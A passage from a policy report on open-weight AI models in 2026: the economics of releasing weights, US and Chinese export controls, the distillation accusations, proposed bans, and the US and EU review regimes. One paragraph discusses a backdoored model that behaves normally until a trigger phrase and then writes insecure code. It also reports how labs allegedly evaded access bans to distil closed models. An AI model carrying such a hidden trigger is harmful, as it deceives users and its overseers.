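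Amazon is in a similar position with Ergo. Most customers will have to rent machines to run a model of that size, and Amazon is one of the largest companies that rent them out. Amazon is less likely than Nvidia to keep the customer, since an open model can be moved to another cloud. But Amazon also sells access to other companies' models and owns a stake in Anthropic, so Ergo doesn't have to pay for itself through token sales. The financial benefit to either company is hard to measure, because customers run open and closed models on the same chips and in the same clouds.

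### Investors' money

Investors are paying for much of the research at Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that a funding round in September valued Moonshot at $50 billion, while DeepSeek was valued at about $74 billion and Z.ai was worth $66 billion on the stock market. Moonshot's valuation was more than 160 times its annualised revenue in June. By then, its sales had tripled in about three months, and they have probably risen since K3, but investors are clearly paying for profits they expect much later.

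Investors' confidence can change quickly. Z.ai first sold shares to the public in January at 116.2 Hong Kong dollars each. The price reached 2,980 on 22 June, ten days after the US order against Anthropic's models, and had fallen to 1,195 by the end of August. Z.ai could still raise a lot of money at that price, but a company that depends on new investment to train each model would be in trouble if its share price kept falling like this.

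Some investors may accept a lower return because they benefit in other ways. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent, which sell cloud computing, and the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile. Investors also press developers to charge for their models. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes Moonshot's plan to list in two cities partly to its need for cash. In TMTPost's view, the revenue-sharing agreements are meant to show future shareholders that Moonshot has a lasting source of income.

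### Why companies open and close their models

Z.ai and Moonshot both switched from closed flagship models to open ones, partly to get attention. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company released the weights of its later ones, according to Interconnected. Z.ai's flagship was still a closed model in 2024, but Li Zixuan, a product director there, said the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li as saying that a company has to "expand the cake first" and then take a bite. Li added that Z.ai could not enter the American market with a closed model because "people just don't accept your API".

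Li's account fits how Z.ai makes money. Open weights let a wary American company try GLM on its own machines or through an American host, without sending data to China. Some of those users may later pay for Z.ai's own service. But Z.ai has an interest in giving this explanation, and its other possible reasons for releasing the weights are less flattering. One is the chip shortage, which makes it more attractive to let other hosts serve customers. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States.

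Alibaba has the computing power and has repeatedly changed its mind about publishing weights. It kept Qwen 3 Max closed, and Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January that the technical team wanted to publish the weights in full while management cared more about API revenue. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba also kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, but in August it released Qwen3.8-Max, its first Max model with public weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) reports that by then Alibaba was following Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

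Three months later Alibaba closed its flagship again, launching Qwen4-Max on 16 November as a hosted service and saying it would publish only smaller Qwen4 models. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, gives the price as $1.50 per million input tokens, half what Moonshot charged for K3. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen4-Max came first in only 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led the other 12, and Alibaba did not claim to have overtaken its rivals.

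Alibaba's announcement gave no reason for withholding the weights. Webster's explanation for the Qwen 3.6 decision probably applies here too. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, so it can serve more users than a start-up can and then sell them other services. Political pressure is another possible cause, since China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba and others by July about limits on the most advanced models. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the government had probably not stopped such releases in general.

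Meta has also switched between open and closed releases. Its Llama models were the most common starting point for national AI projects, with 14 of the 36 uses of a base model in the index that Consensus Drift describes. Meta then kept its Muse Spark model closed. Alexandr Wang, its AI chief, said Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", after tests put its chemical and biological abilities in Meta's "high risk" category before safeguards were applied. Meta has since published weights under the name Muse Spark Open. The safety concern may have been genuine, but keeping its best model closed also suited Meta commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

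OpenAI publishes the weights of some models while selling access to stronger ones. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) explains that gpt-oss could reach governments that are not allowed to send data to an outside cloud, and that other developers' improvements would benefit everyone who used it. OpenAI also hoped more countries would build on American technology. It can get all of these benefits without giving away its main product.

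### A lasting business or a phase?

Much of this supports the view that openness is temporary. Z.ai and Moonshot released the weights of their flagship models partly to become better known, and they gain less from the attention now that they are famous. A developer that catches up with the closed leaders also gives up more revenue by publishing its weights, because it could charge higher prices for a model that no open model matches. Moonshot has already started to collect payments from other companies that host its models.

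But some reasons to publish weights last longer. American customers may remain wary of a Chinese API however good the model is. Chipmakers will want cheap, widely used models for as long as they sell chips. New challengers will keep appearing, and publishing weights is a quick way to get noticed, which may be why Amazon did so with Ergo. Keeping a model closed doesn't fully protect it, since rivals may be able to copy some of its skills through distillation.

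Companies will most likely keep publishing small models and ones somewhat behind the best, because this costs them little and brings in customers for something else. Strong open flagships will probably continue too, but from a changing set of companies and often on stricter terms, so a government can't assume that the company it relies on today will publish its next model. Moonshot will be a useful test after it lists its shares. If it keeps publishing its best weights and large hosts pay for them, releasing flagships could become a business that no longer needs investors to cover its losses.

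### Is there a market failure?

The argument for public funding is that a developer of open weights collects only part of the value it creates, not simply that it loses money. Rival hosts, businesses that fine-tune the model and users who run it for free all benefit from its work, and economists call these benefits spillovers. Suppose a model would cost $100 million to train and be worth a total of $300 million to its users, but its developer could collect only $60 million. The developer wouldn't train it, even though doing so would make society $200 million better off.

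Keeping a model closed might make it profitable enough to build, but a developer that charges well above the cost of running it turns away people who would have paid that cost. Those people could have used a copy of the weights without taking anything away from anyone else. Patents create the same problem for medicines, which is why governments also fund basic research directly.

Moonshot, Z.ai, Amazon and Nvidia are all publishing strong models in late 2026 without being paid to, which weakens this argument for subsidies. A subsidy for another general coding model could replace money that investors or chipmakers would have spent. A release can also harm people, and the developer doesn't pay for the damage when others use its model in attacks. A government that subsidised a release because of its wider benefits would have to count that damage too.

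The case is stronger for things developers have little reason to provide. A model for a language with few speakers may never attract enough paying customers. Hardly any developers publish all their training data, although researchers would benefit from it. Developers also have weak incentives to build better safeguards.

Governments may also want protection in case companies stop releasing open models. National projects depend heavily on a few suppliers, and US companies made nearly two-thirds of the base models in the index. Rio de Janeiro, for example, built its model on Qwen without paying for Qwen's training, and Alibaba could then keep Qwen4-Max closed without owing the city anything. Each project that relies on Llama or Qwen would be better off if someone guaranteed a successor, but none has much reason to pay for one that all the others could use for free. The same applies to countries,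 so it is hard to decide who should pay. How they might share the cost is covered in a later section.

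## What can export controls and bans do once weights are public?

Export controls cannot take back weights that anyone can already download, and US export law mostly doesn't apply to them. Governments can still make the next model harder to train, stop public bodies and businesses from using certain models, or intervene before a developer uploads the weights. The United States has mainly restricted chips, and in 2026 it added warnings and purchasing rules aimed at Chinese companies. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from developers in China, so the Chinese government can act before release. In October 2026 it proposed a licensing system for doing so.

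### The published-information exclusion

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an exporter first checks whether an item is covered and, if it is, whether it needs a licence for the intended country and customer. Published software and technology generally aren't covered, so the exporter doesn't need to check for a licence requirement.

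Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, software or technology counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a website open to everyone is one accepted way to publish it. Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December. Sending the weights to an engineer in another country in November would have been an export and might have needed a licence. Now that the weights are public, anyone can send the same file abroad without asking the Commerce Department.

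The exclusion covers only what the developer published. If a bank fine-tunes Ergo and doesn't publish the new weights, the rules apply to them. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers models released under custom licences. The MIT licence clearly lets anyone pass a model on, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to negotiate first. An American developer that copied those terms might have to argue that they don't restrict distribution.

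The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exclusion by adding an exception for very capable weights, as it already does for some published encryption software and some files for 3D-printing guns. But that would mostly bind American developers and wouldn't affect copies already abroad. It also wouldn't keep Chinese models out of the United States, because an American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing it.

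### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration tried to control weights directly in its last week in office. Its AI diffusion rule of 13 January 2025 required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. According to the law firm guide *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (King & Spalding, 2025), the rule covered a model if its developer had not published the weights and had used more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train it. Companies based in 18 allied and partner countries could receive such weights under an exception if they stored them securely. The Commerce Department would normally have refused applications for companies based anywhere else.

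The rule exempted open-weight models of any size, which made little practical difference at the time because no known open-weight model had used that much computing. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption makes sense, because there is little point in guarding weights if people can download something better, but it makes the rule's coverage depend on what other developers release. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best public closed model in general ability, so a similar rule today might cover only closed models from the last few months. A Chinese developer could reduce that coverage further by publishing a better open-weight model.

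The rule would also have covered some closed models trained abroad on advanced chips made with US technology, including fine-tuned and compressed versions. A foreign developer could have avoided it by publishing the weights, so the rule would have given developers a reason to release their models even though it was meant to keep advanced AI from spreading.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was to take effect, and Cheung and Wang had found no replacement as of August 2026. The chip controls that began in October 2022 and the published-information exclusion both stayed in place. Closed weights lost their special licence requirement, although the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that Commerce can still restrict a named model by letter. Cheung and Wang write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights, which is about right for published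 models but overstated for closed ones. They also cite the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who pointed out in June that an upload to Hugging Face still counts as publication under US law, so American regulators find it hard to block the spread of Chinese models.

### Chips and rented computers

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most obvious one, since a developer can't publish a model it couldn't train.

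There is fairly good evidence that chip controls have held Chinese developers back, but they clearly haven't stopped them from publishing strong models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but that DeepSeek still built highly competitive open models. One reason is that developers can get more out of each chip with better algorithms and model designs. DeepSeek's founder has said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. The controls explain only part of the shortage of computing power, though, because Chinese companies also spend much less. Cheung and Wang put 2025 AI spending at $350 billion or more for the four biggest American technology companies, and at under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts combined.

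Controls can also speed up the search for substitutes. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) describes a study of a 2007 US rule on exports to China. Imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Stout concludes that export controls gain time at best, and that their value depends on how the United States uses that time.

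A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. The Commerce Department then restricted this kind of access with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the licence is for the chips, the department may not have to decide whether renting out a computer is itself an export.

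Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That implies a gap of about six months now. If each new Moonshot model arrived three months behind the best closed model, and nobody else published a better open one, the lag would grow to nine months before the next release at the current pace, or fifteen months if releases were a year apart.

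Defenders would then have more time to prepare, but lawful users would spend much of the year with an outdated model. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because the rule requires licences and may not cut off all of Moonshot's rented computing, and DeepSeek, Amazon and others would go on publishing. The rule also can't affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out two weeks before it took effect.

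### The dispute over distillation

US officials also accuse Chinese developers of catching up by distilling American models. On 8 September three US security agencies published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

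According to the agencies, the companies send their requests through APIs, remote cloud providers and resellers that hide who the customer is. They use grey-market proxies called "transfer stations" to get around the American developers' ban on users in China. Teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and their software switches to another route when one is blocked. The companies also try to make the models reveal their step-by-step reasoning, which is useful for training a student model.

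Closed developers may find it hard to spot other laboratories collecting their models' outputs. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

The agencies' most disputed claim is that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The volume of tokens doesn't settle this. Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pretraining, but a few good examples late in training can improve a model a lot. Kratsios said that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3, because the June order had taken it offline. Moonshot could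 have collected enough answers in that time to refine K3, but it could hardly have used them to build most of a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, didn't think distillation could account for K3's performance, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). His view carries weight because OpenAI is one of the companies that would benefit if people blamed Chinese progress on copying. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers, perhaps a great deal with particular skills, but the public evidence doesn't show that they would be far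 behind without it.

The advisory recommends defences but is not binding. Stout thinks closed developers are best placed to stop distillation because they can see how people open accounts, pay and phrase their requests. Stout argues that if the government restricted open models instead, it would protect those companies from the results of their own weak security and give them less reason to improve it. Stout seems right about the incentives, although a company acting alone can't do much about proxies abroad. Even perfect defences would come too late for models that are already public. A developer that copied answers from Claude may have broken Anthropic's terms of use, but that alone does not make it illegal for a hospital to download the resulting weights.

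### What US officials proposed in July

Kratsios made his accusation six days after Moonshot unveiled K3. A few hours later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose sanctions and use the Entity List, and said that "open source is not open season on American IP". The Entity List names foreign companies that American firms may not supply with certain goods, software or technology without a licence. Cheung and Wang note that by then people in Washington were also discussing a ban on open-weight models from certain countries and labels showing a model's country of origin. Uren repeats a claim that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The claim comes from a source Axios described as close to the administration.

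As of early December, the administration does not appear to have adopted a general ban or a labelling rule, or put Moonshot on the Entity List, but it has taken narrower steps.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it binds, or would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on models from certain countries | Under discussion in July, apparently not adopted | US businesses, and perhaps hosts and individual users |
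| Country-of-origin labels | Under discussion in July, apparently not adopted | Whoever distributes or sells the models |
| Entity List or sanctions over distillation | Threatened in July, apparently not used against Moonshot | American companies that deal with the listed developer |
| Removal of DeepSeek from federal systems | In force | Federal civilian agencies, and indirectly their suppliers |
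| Advisory on distillation | Published in September | Nobody |
| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Companies that need a licence for the chips |

In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies that ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) links to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property. That is a separate issue from open weights.

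The Department of Homeland Security's DeepSeek order restricts the use of open models by federal civilian agencies. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the department issued the order on 24 July, although the public notice came only on 20 October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products, remove them from their systems, and do the same with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". They may ask for an exception within 60 days of the order. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended in September, before the notice was published, but the notice doesn't explain how to count them. The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems, and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still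 use DeepSeek.

Most of the department's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service and phone app. It warned that the company's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' systems, and that staff might type sensitive information into the app. None of this applies to an agency that runs the weights on its own machines. The department also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is its only reason that does apply. The order still covers products built on DeepSeek's models, wherever they run. A supplier that wants government customers may find it simplest to avoid DeepSeek.

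### What a wider ban could reach

An Entity List designation would not stop Americans from using a listed company's models. As Stout explains, the list restricts exports to the company, while a user who downloads a public model exports nothing. Designating Moonshot would mainly affect its American technology suppliers. Financial sanctions could go further, because the Treasury can forbid payments. They might end Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue from K3, but would have less effect on a host that uses GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and pays Z.ai nothing. Sanctions would therefore most hurt open-weight developers that charge for their models.

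The government could also act against the websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, or forbid certain transactions, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. A ban on the files themselves would be harder to defend in court. The main law giving the president emergency powers over trade exempts informational materials, and judges relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects measures against services and transactions to have the best chance of surviving in court. Stout opposes a ban, but such measures are also easier to enforce, because officials can inspect a cloud company's contracts and accounts and have no such records for a programmer with a copy on a hard disk.

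Any rule based on a model's origin would also have to define origin, and many American models are altered versions of Chinese ones. Counting these versions as Chinese would ban a large part of what American developers offer, while exempting them would let a company get around the ban with a little fine-tuning. A label would still let users choose the model, but officials would have to define origin for that too.

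### The arguments for and against a ban

Supporters of restrictions worry that a developer could train a model to act normally until it meets a certain phrase, and then to write code with a security hole. Nobody can find this hidden behaviour by reading the weights, and testers may never try the right phrase. Running the model offline would stop it from sending data to China but would not make its code safe. The concern is reasonable for a ministry or a power company. But the specific flaws that Homeland Security cites are in DeepSeek's iPhone app, not in the weights, and a closed or American model could also contain hidden behaviour. The risk is therefore a better argument for strict rules on sensitive systems than for a ban for everyone.

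Another concern is that a business that builds on Qwen depends on Alibaba for the next version. But switching to another open model is easier than replacing a telephone network. A ban would also make American companies more dependent on the few domestic developers of closed models.

The complaint about unfair copying combines two grievances, distillation and price. Governments and companies can tackle distillation at the API, where it happens. On price, Ball sees the free models partly as China's usual "aggressive exports", which makes them sound like dumping, or selling goods below cost to ruin foreign competitors. Stout replies that dumping normally pays off only if the seller can raise prices later, which a company giving away its weights can hardly do. But a developer can win customers with free weights and then close its next model, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. The old weights limit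 how much it can charge, but only until they are out of date.

The main argument against a ban is that the people most likely to misuse a model would ignore the ban. A criminal group can download Kimi K3.1 Pro from a mirror in another country. Legitimate users would obey and lose a cheap model that they can run on their own hardware. Uren expects people to misuse open models as they become more capable, but opposes an outright ban because these models fill a gap that the American closed developers leave. The main example is Hugging Face's investigation in July, which relied on GLM-5.2.

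Restrictions on America's own open models would create different problems. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to check each user's identity, which would defeat the purpose of open access and do little to prevent misuse inside the country. Another article there warns that if the United States stopped developing open-weight models, universities, start-ups and governments elsewhere would build on Chinese models instead. Both arguments are strong now, but they would be weaker if China also stopped publishing its models.

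People can oppose bans on open models and still support regulating them. Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but criticises the industry's July campaign for implying that open models need no rules to reduce risk. A ban based on nationality is a poor substitute for such rules because it would block a harmless Chinese translation model and allow an American model that could build exploits.

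### China's three tiers and the July talks

At a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested sorting models into three tiers by sensitivity, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers of basic, general-purpose models would only file information with the regulator. Strategic and frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers of core technology that affects national security would in principle not publish it, or would open it only within strict limits.

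Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, that standard would have stopped the release of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai advertised as having found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities. A workable rule would need a threshold, because almost any good programming model can find some vulnerabilities.

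A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models does little to change the threat to China's national security, since most people lack the computers to run them at a threatening scale and the United States already has stronger models. But an attacker can rent computers or buy access from a host, and the engineer's argument doesn't cover ordinary crime or harm outside China.

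In July Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the talks covered models not yet released. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Later that month a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the case for tiers to the public.

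### The draft of 16 October

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (商务部、科技部, 2026), includes 23 AI technologies, such as those for large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November.

The AI entries depend partly on who supplied the training data. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the draft bans exports of core technology from models trained on the most sensitive national data. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), other models are restricted if they meet any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 calculations in training, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The United States had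 used the same 10^26 threshold in its diffusion rule.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the limit of 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. 荣 expects Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to escape real restrictions because their weights are already public. This doesn't apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

The announcement's exemption covers only technology that "has already entered the public domain" (已……进入公共领域) through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. This clearly includes K3, but a model that its developer has not yet uploaded is not yet public. For new releases, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, and that exporters could more or less go ahead as soon as they had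 declared the export (即报即出).

So the developer of a restricted model would declare a new release, get a licence automatically and publish the weights, which would then be outside the controls. The ministry would learn about the release beforehand. If it later wanted to hold a model back, it would only need to stop granting the licence automatically, because the procedure would already exist.

Hacking could be a harder case. The draft bans exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restricts technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. It's unclear from the official explanation whether these rules cover only specialised tools, which would hardly affect open models, or also general models with these skills, in which case GLM-5.3's successor might need more than an automatic licence.

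The draft treats hosted access more leniently than sending weights abroad. A foreigner's use of a restricted Chinese model through an API, website or app would not count as an export, nor would running a lightweight version on a device. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count, though the developer could get an automatic licence if it used its own cloud there. A foreign bank could therefore download a published Chinese model, but would need the ministry's approval to have an unpublished one installed on its own servers.

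Although the final list has not yet taken effect, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including exports that had already begun. They must register when they transfer ownership to someone abroad, license the technology for use abroad or come under foreign control, or when the ministry tells them to. They must give the recipient, the destination and the expected price on the form.

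These questions suit a sale between two companies much better than an upload that anyone can download. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta, a deal the Chinese government blocked in April 2026. It is less clear whether the registration duty covers open-source releases. An MIT licence permits use abroad, but the developer has no single recipient to name. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks into the registration period, so the interim rules evidently did not prevent a major release.

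### How the two governments' methods differ

Both governments leave weights alone once they are public, but they differ on almost everything that happens earlier.

| | United States | China, under the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already public | Outside export controls | Outside export controls |
| A new open release | No licence for published weights | An automatic licence if the model is restricted |
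| Closed weights sent abroad | No special rule since May 2025, but Commerce can restrict a named model by letter | A licence if the model is restricted, and a ban if it was trained on the most sensitive data |
| Foreigners' use of a hosted model | Treated as an export in the June 2026 order | Not an export |
| Computing abroad | A licence for chips that serve Chinese companies on a significant scale | An automatic licence for Chinese companies' own data centres |

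The US and China differ most surprisingly on hosted access. In June the US government cut foreigners off from two hosted models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. China's draft would let foreigners use the country's best models through an API but restrict the transfer of unpublished weights. The Chinese approach is easier to defend on security grounds, because a host can still monitor its customers and refuse them service. It also suits Chinese companies that want foreign revenue.

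The US and Chinese governments can both add requirements case by case. The US Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter to a single company, and the Chinese ministry can order registration in cases that its announcement does not list. So a developer in either country can't be sure from the published rules alone that it will be free to release its next model.

Each government also says its own controls protect security and accuses the other of going too far. China's commerce ministry says its draft is routine and not aimed at any particular country. Four days after publishing the draft, the ministry called the DeepSeek order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

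Uren predicted in July that the US and Chinese governments would end the "golden age" of capable open-weight models. That had not happened by December. Moonshot had published a stronger model, and China had proposed to approve open releases automatically. But China has much more direct control over future releases than the United States, which can slow Chinese developers by limiting their chips and keep their models out of its own agencies. If the Chinese ministry stopped granting automatic licences, users everywhere would keep Kimi K3.1 Pro but might never get its successor.

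## Should open models face the same release rules as closed ones?

The main rules now in place differ on whether to treat open and closed models alike. The US government's voluntary review of advanced models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones. The EU excuses open models from some paperwork, but gives the most powerful ones the same duties as closed models. Three proposals in Congress would let the US government block a dangerous release. The strongest argument is for testing open and closed models once they reach the same level of capability, then judging the open model's results more strictly, because its developer can't fix or withdraw it after release.

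### From monitoring to voluntary review

In 2024 the US government chose to monitor open models without restricting them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, studied the question under an executive order from President Biden. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, advised against immediate limits on publishing weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence, develop thresholds for judging it, and keep the option of restricting access. The evidence would include how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones.

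That was a sensible response to limited evidence, but it depended on officials deciding what result would make them act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The lag is now a matter of months, but the US government has never announced what lag it would consider too short.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The testing process is classified. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order has no equivalent process for biology, doesn't mention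 open weights, and doesn't set out what happens to a model that worries the testers. It states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. In practice, large developers may find it hard to decline. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Anthropic had lost two models to a Commerce Department order ten days after Trump signed his own order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing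 system.

### The August exemption

The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August. Three unnamed people cited by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, said it would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering open models made by US companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, assumes that Chinese models are exempt too. The framework's text might settle whether they are, but the White House had not published it by mid-October.

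The framework's secrecy is itself a problem for open developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left them out when it previewed the framework to companies, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A small developer can't easily plan around an exemption it has never read, especially if officials could also withdraw it in secret.

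Open models may have been exempted from review because, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August, they did not yet match the best American closed ones. That reason is weaker now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The exemption lets an American company avoid review by publishing its model's weights.

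### The European Union's relief for open models

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. They normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duties, as long as the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. Developers of these models must still meet the copyright and training-data duties, but those based outside the EU don't need to appoint a representative there.

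Before the EU adopted the AI Act, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and others lobbied for lighter, proportional requirements that recognised open-source development. The relief they got is narrow but logical, because people who can download a model and read about its design have less need for a separate document describing it.

Open models lose this relief when they pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to study but doesn't reduce the damage from an attack that uses it. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate models below that figure. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to attack it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

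These developers run or commission their own tests and don't need approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that misuse of open models is hard to monitor and puts more weight on safeguards before release and on warning later users about risks. In *EU AI Act*, a comment on an earlier draft of that code, Hugging Face worried that some of the draft's choices on systemic risk would be hard on smaller developers.

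A developer can also lose the relief through its licence terms. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a licence doesn't count as free and open-source if the developer charges for access, allows only research use, restricts users above a certain size, or makes some of them buy a separate commercial licence. A developer can still sell optional extras such as support if the model itself stays free. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 qualifies because it uses the MIT licence, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because its licence sets special terms for large hosts. Moonshot would then have to write documentation that Z.ai can skip. If both models pose systemic risk, neither gets the relief.

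The main plan to amend the Act in 2026 was the Commission's "digital omnibus", proposed in November 2025. It mostly proposed later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and left the open-source relief and the 10^25 threshold unchanged.

### Three proposals in Congress

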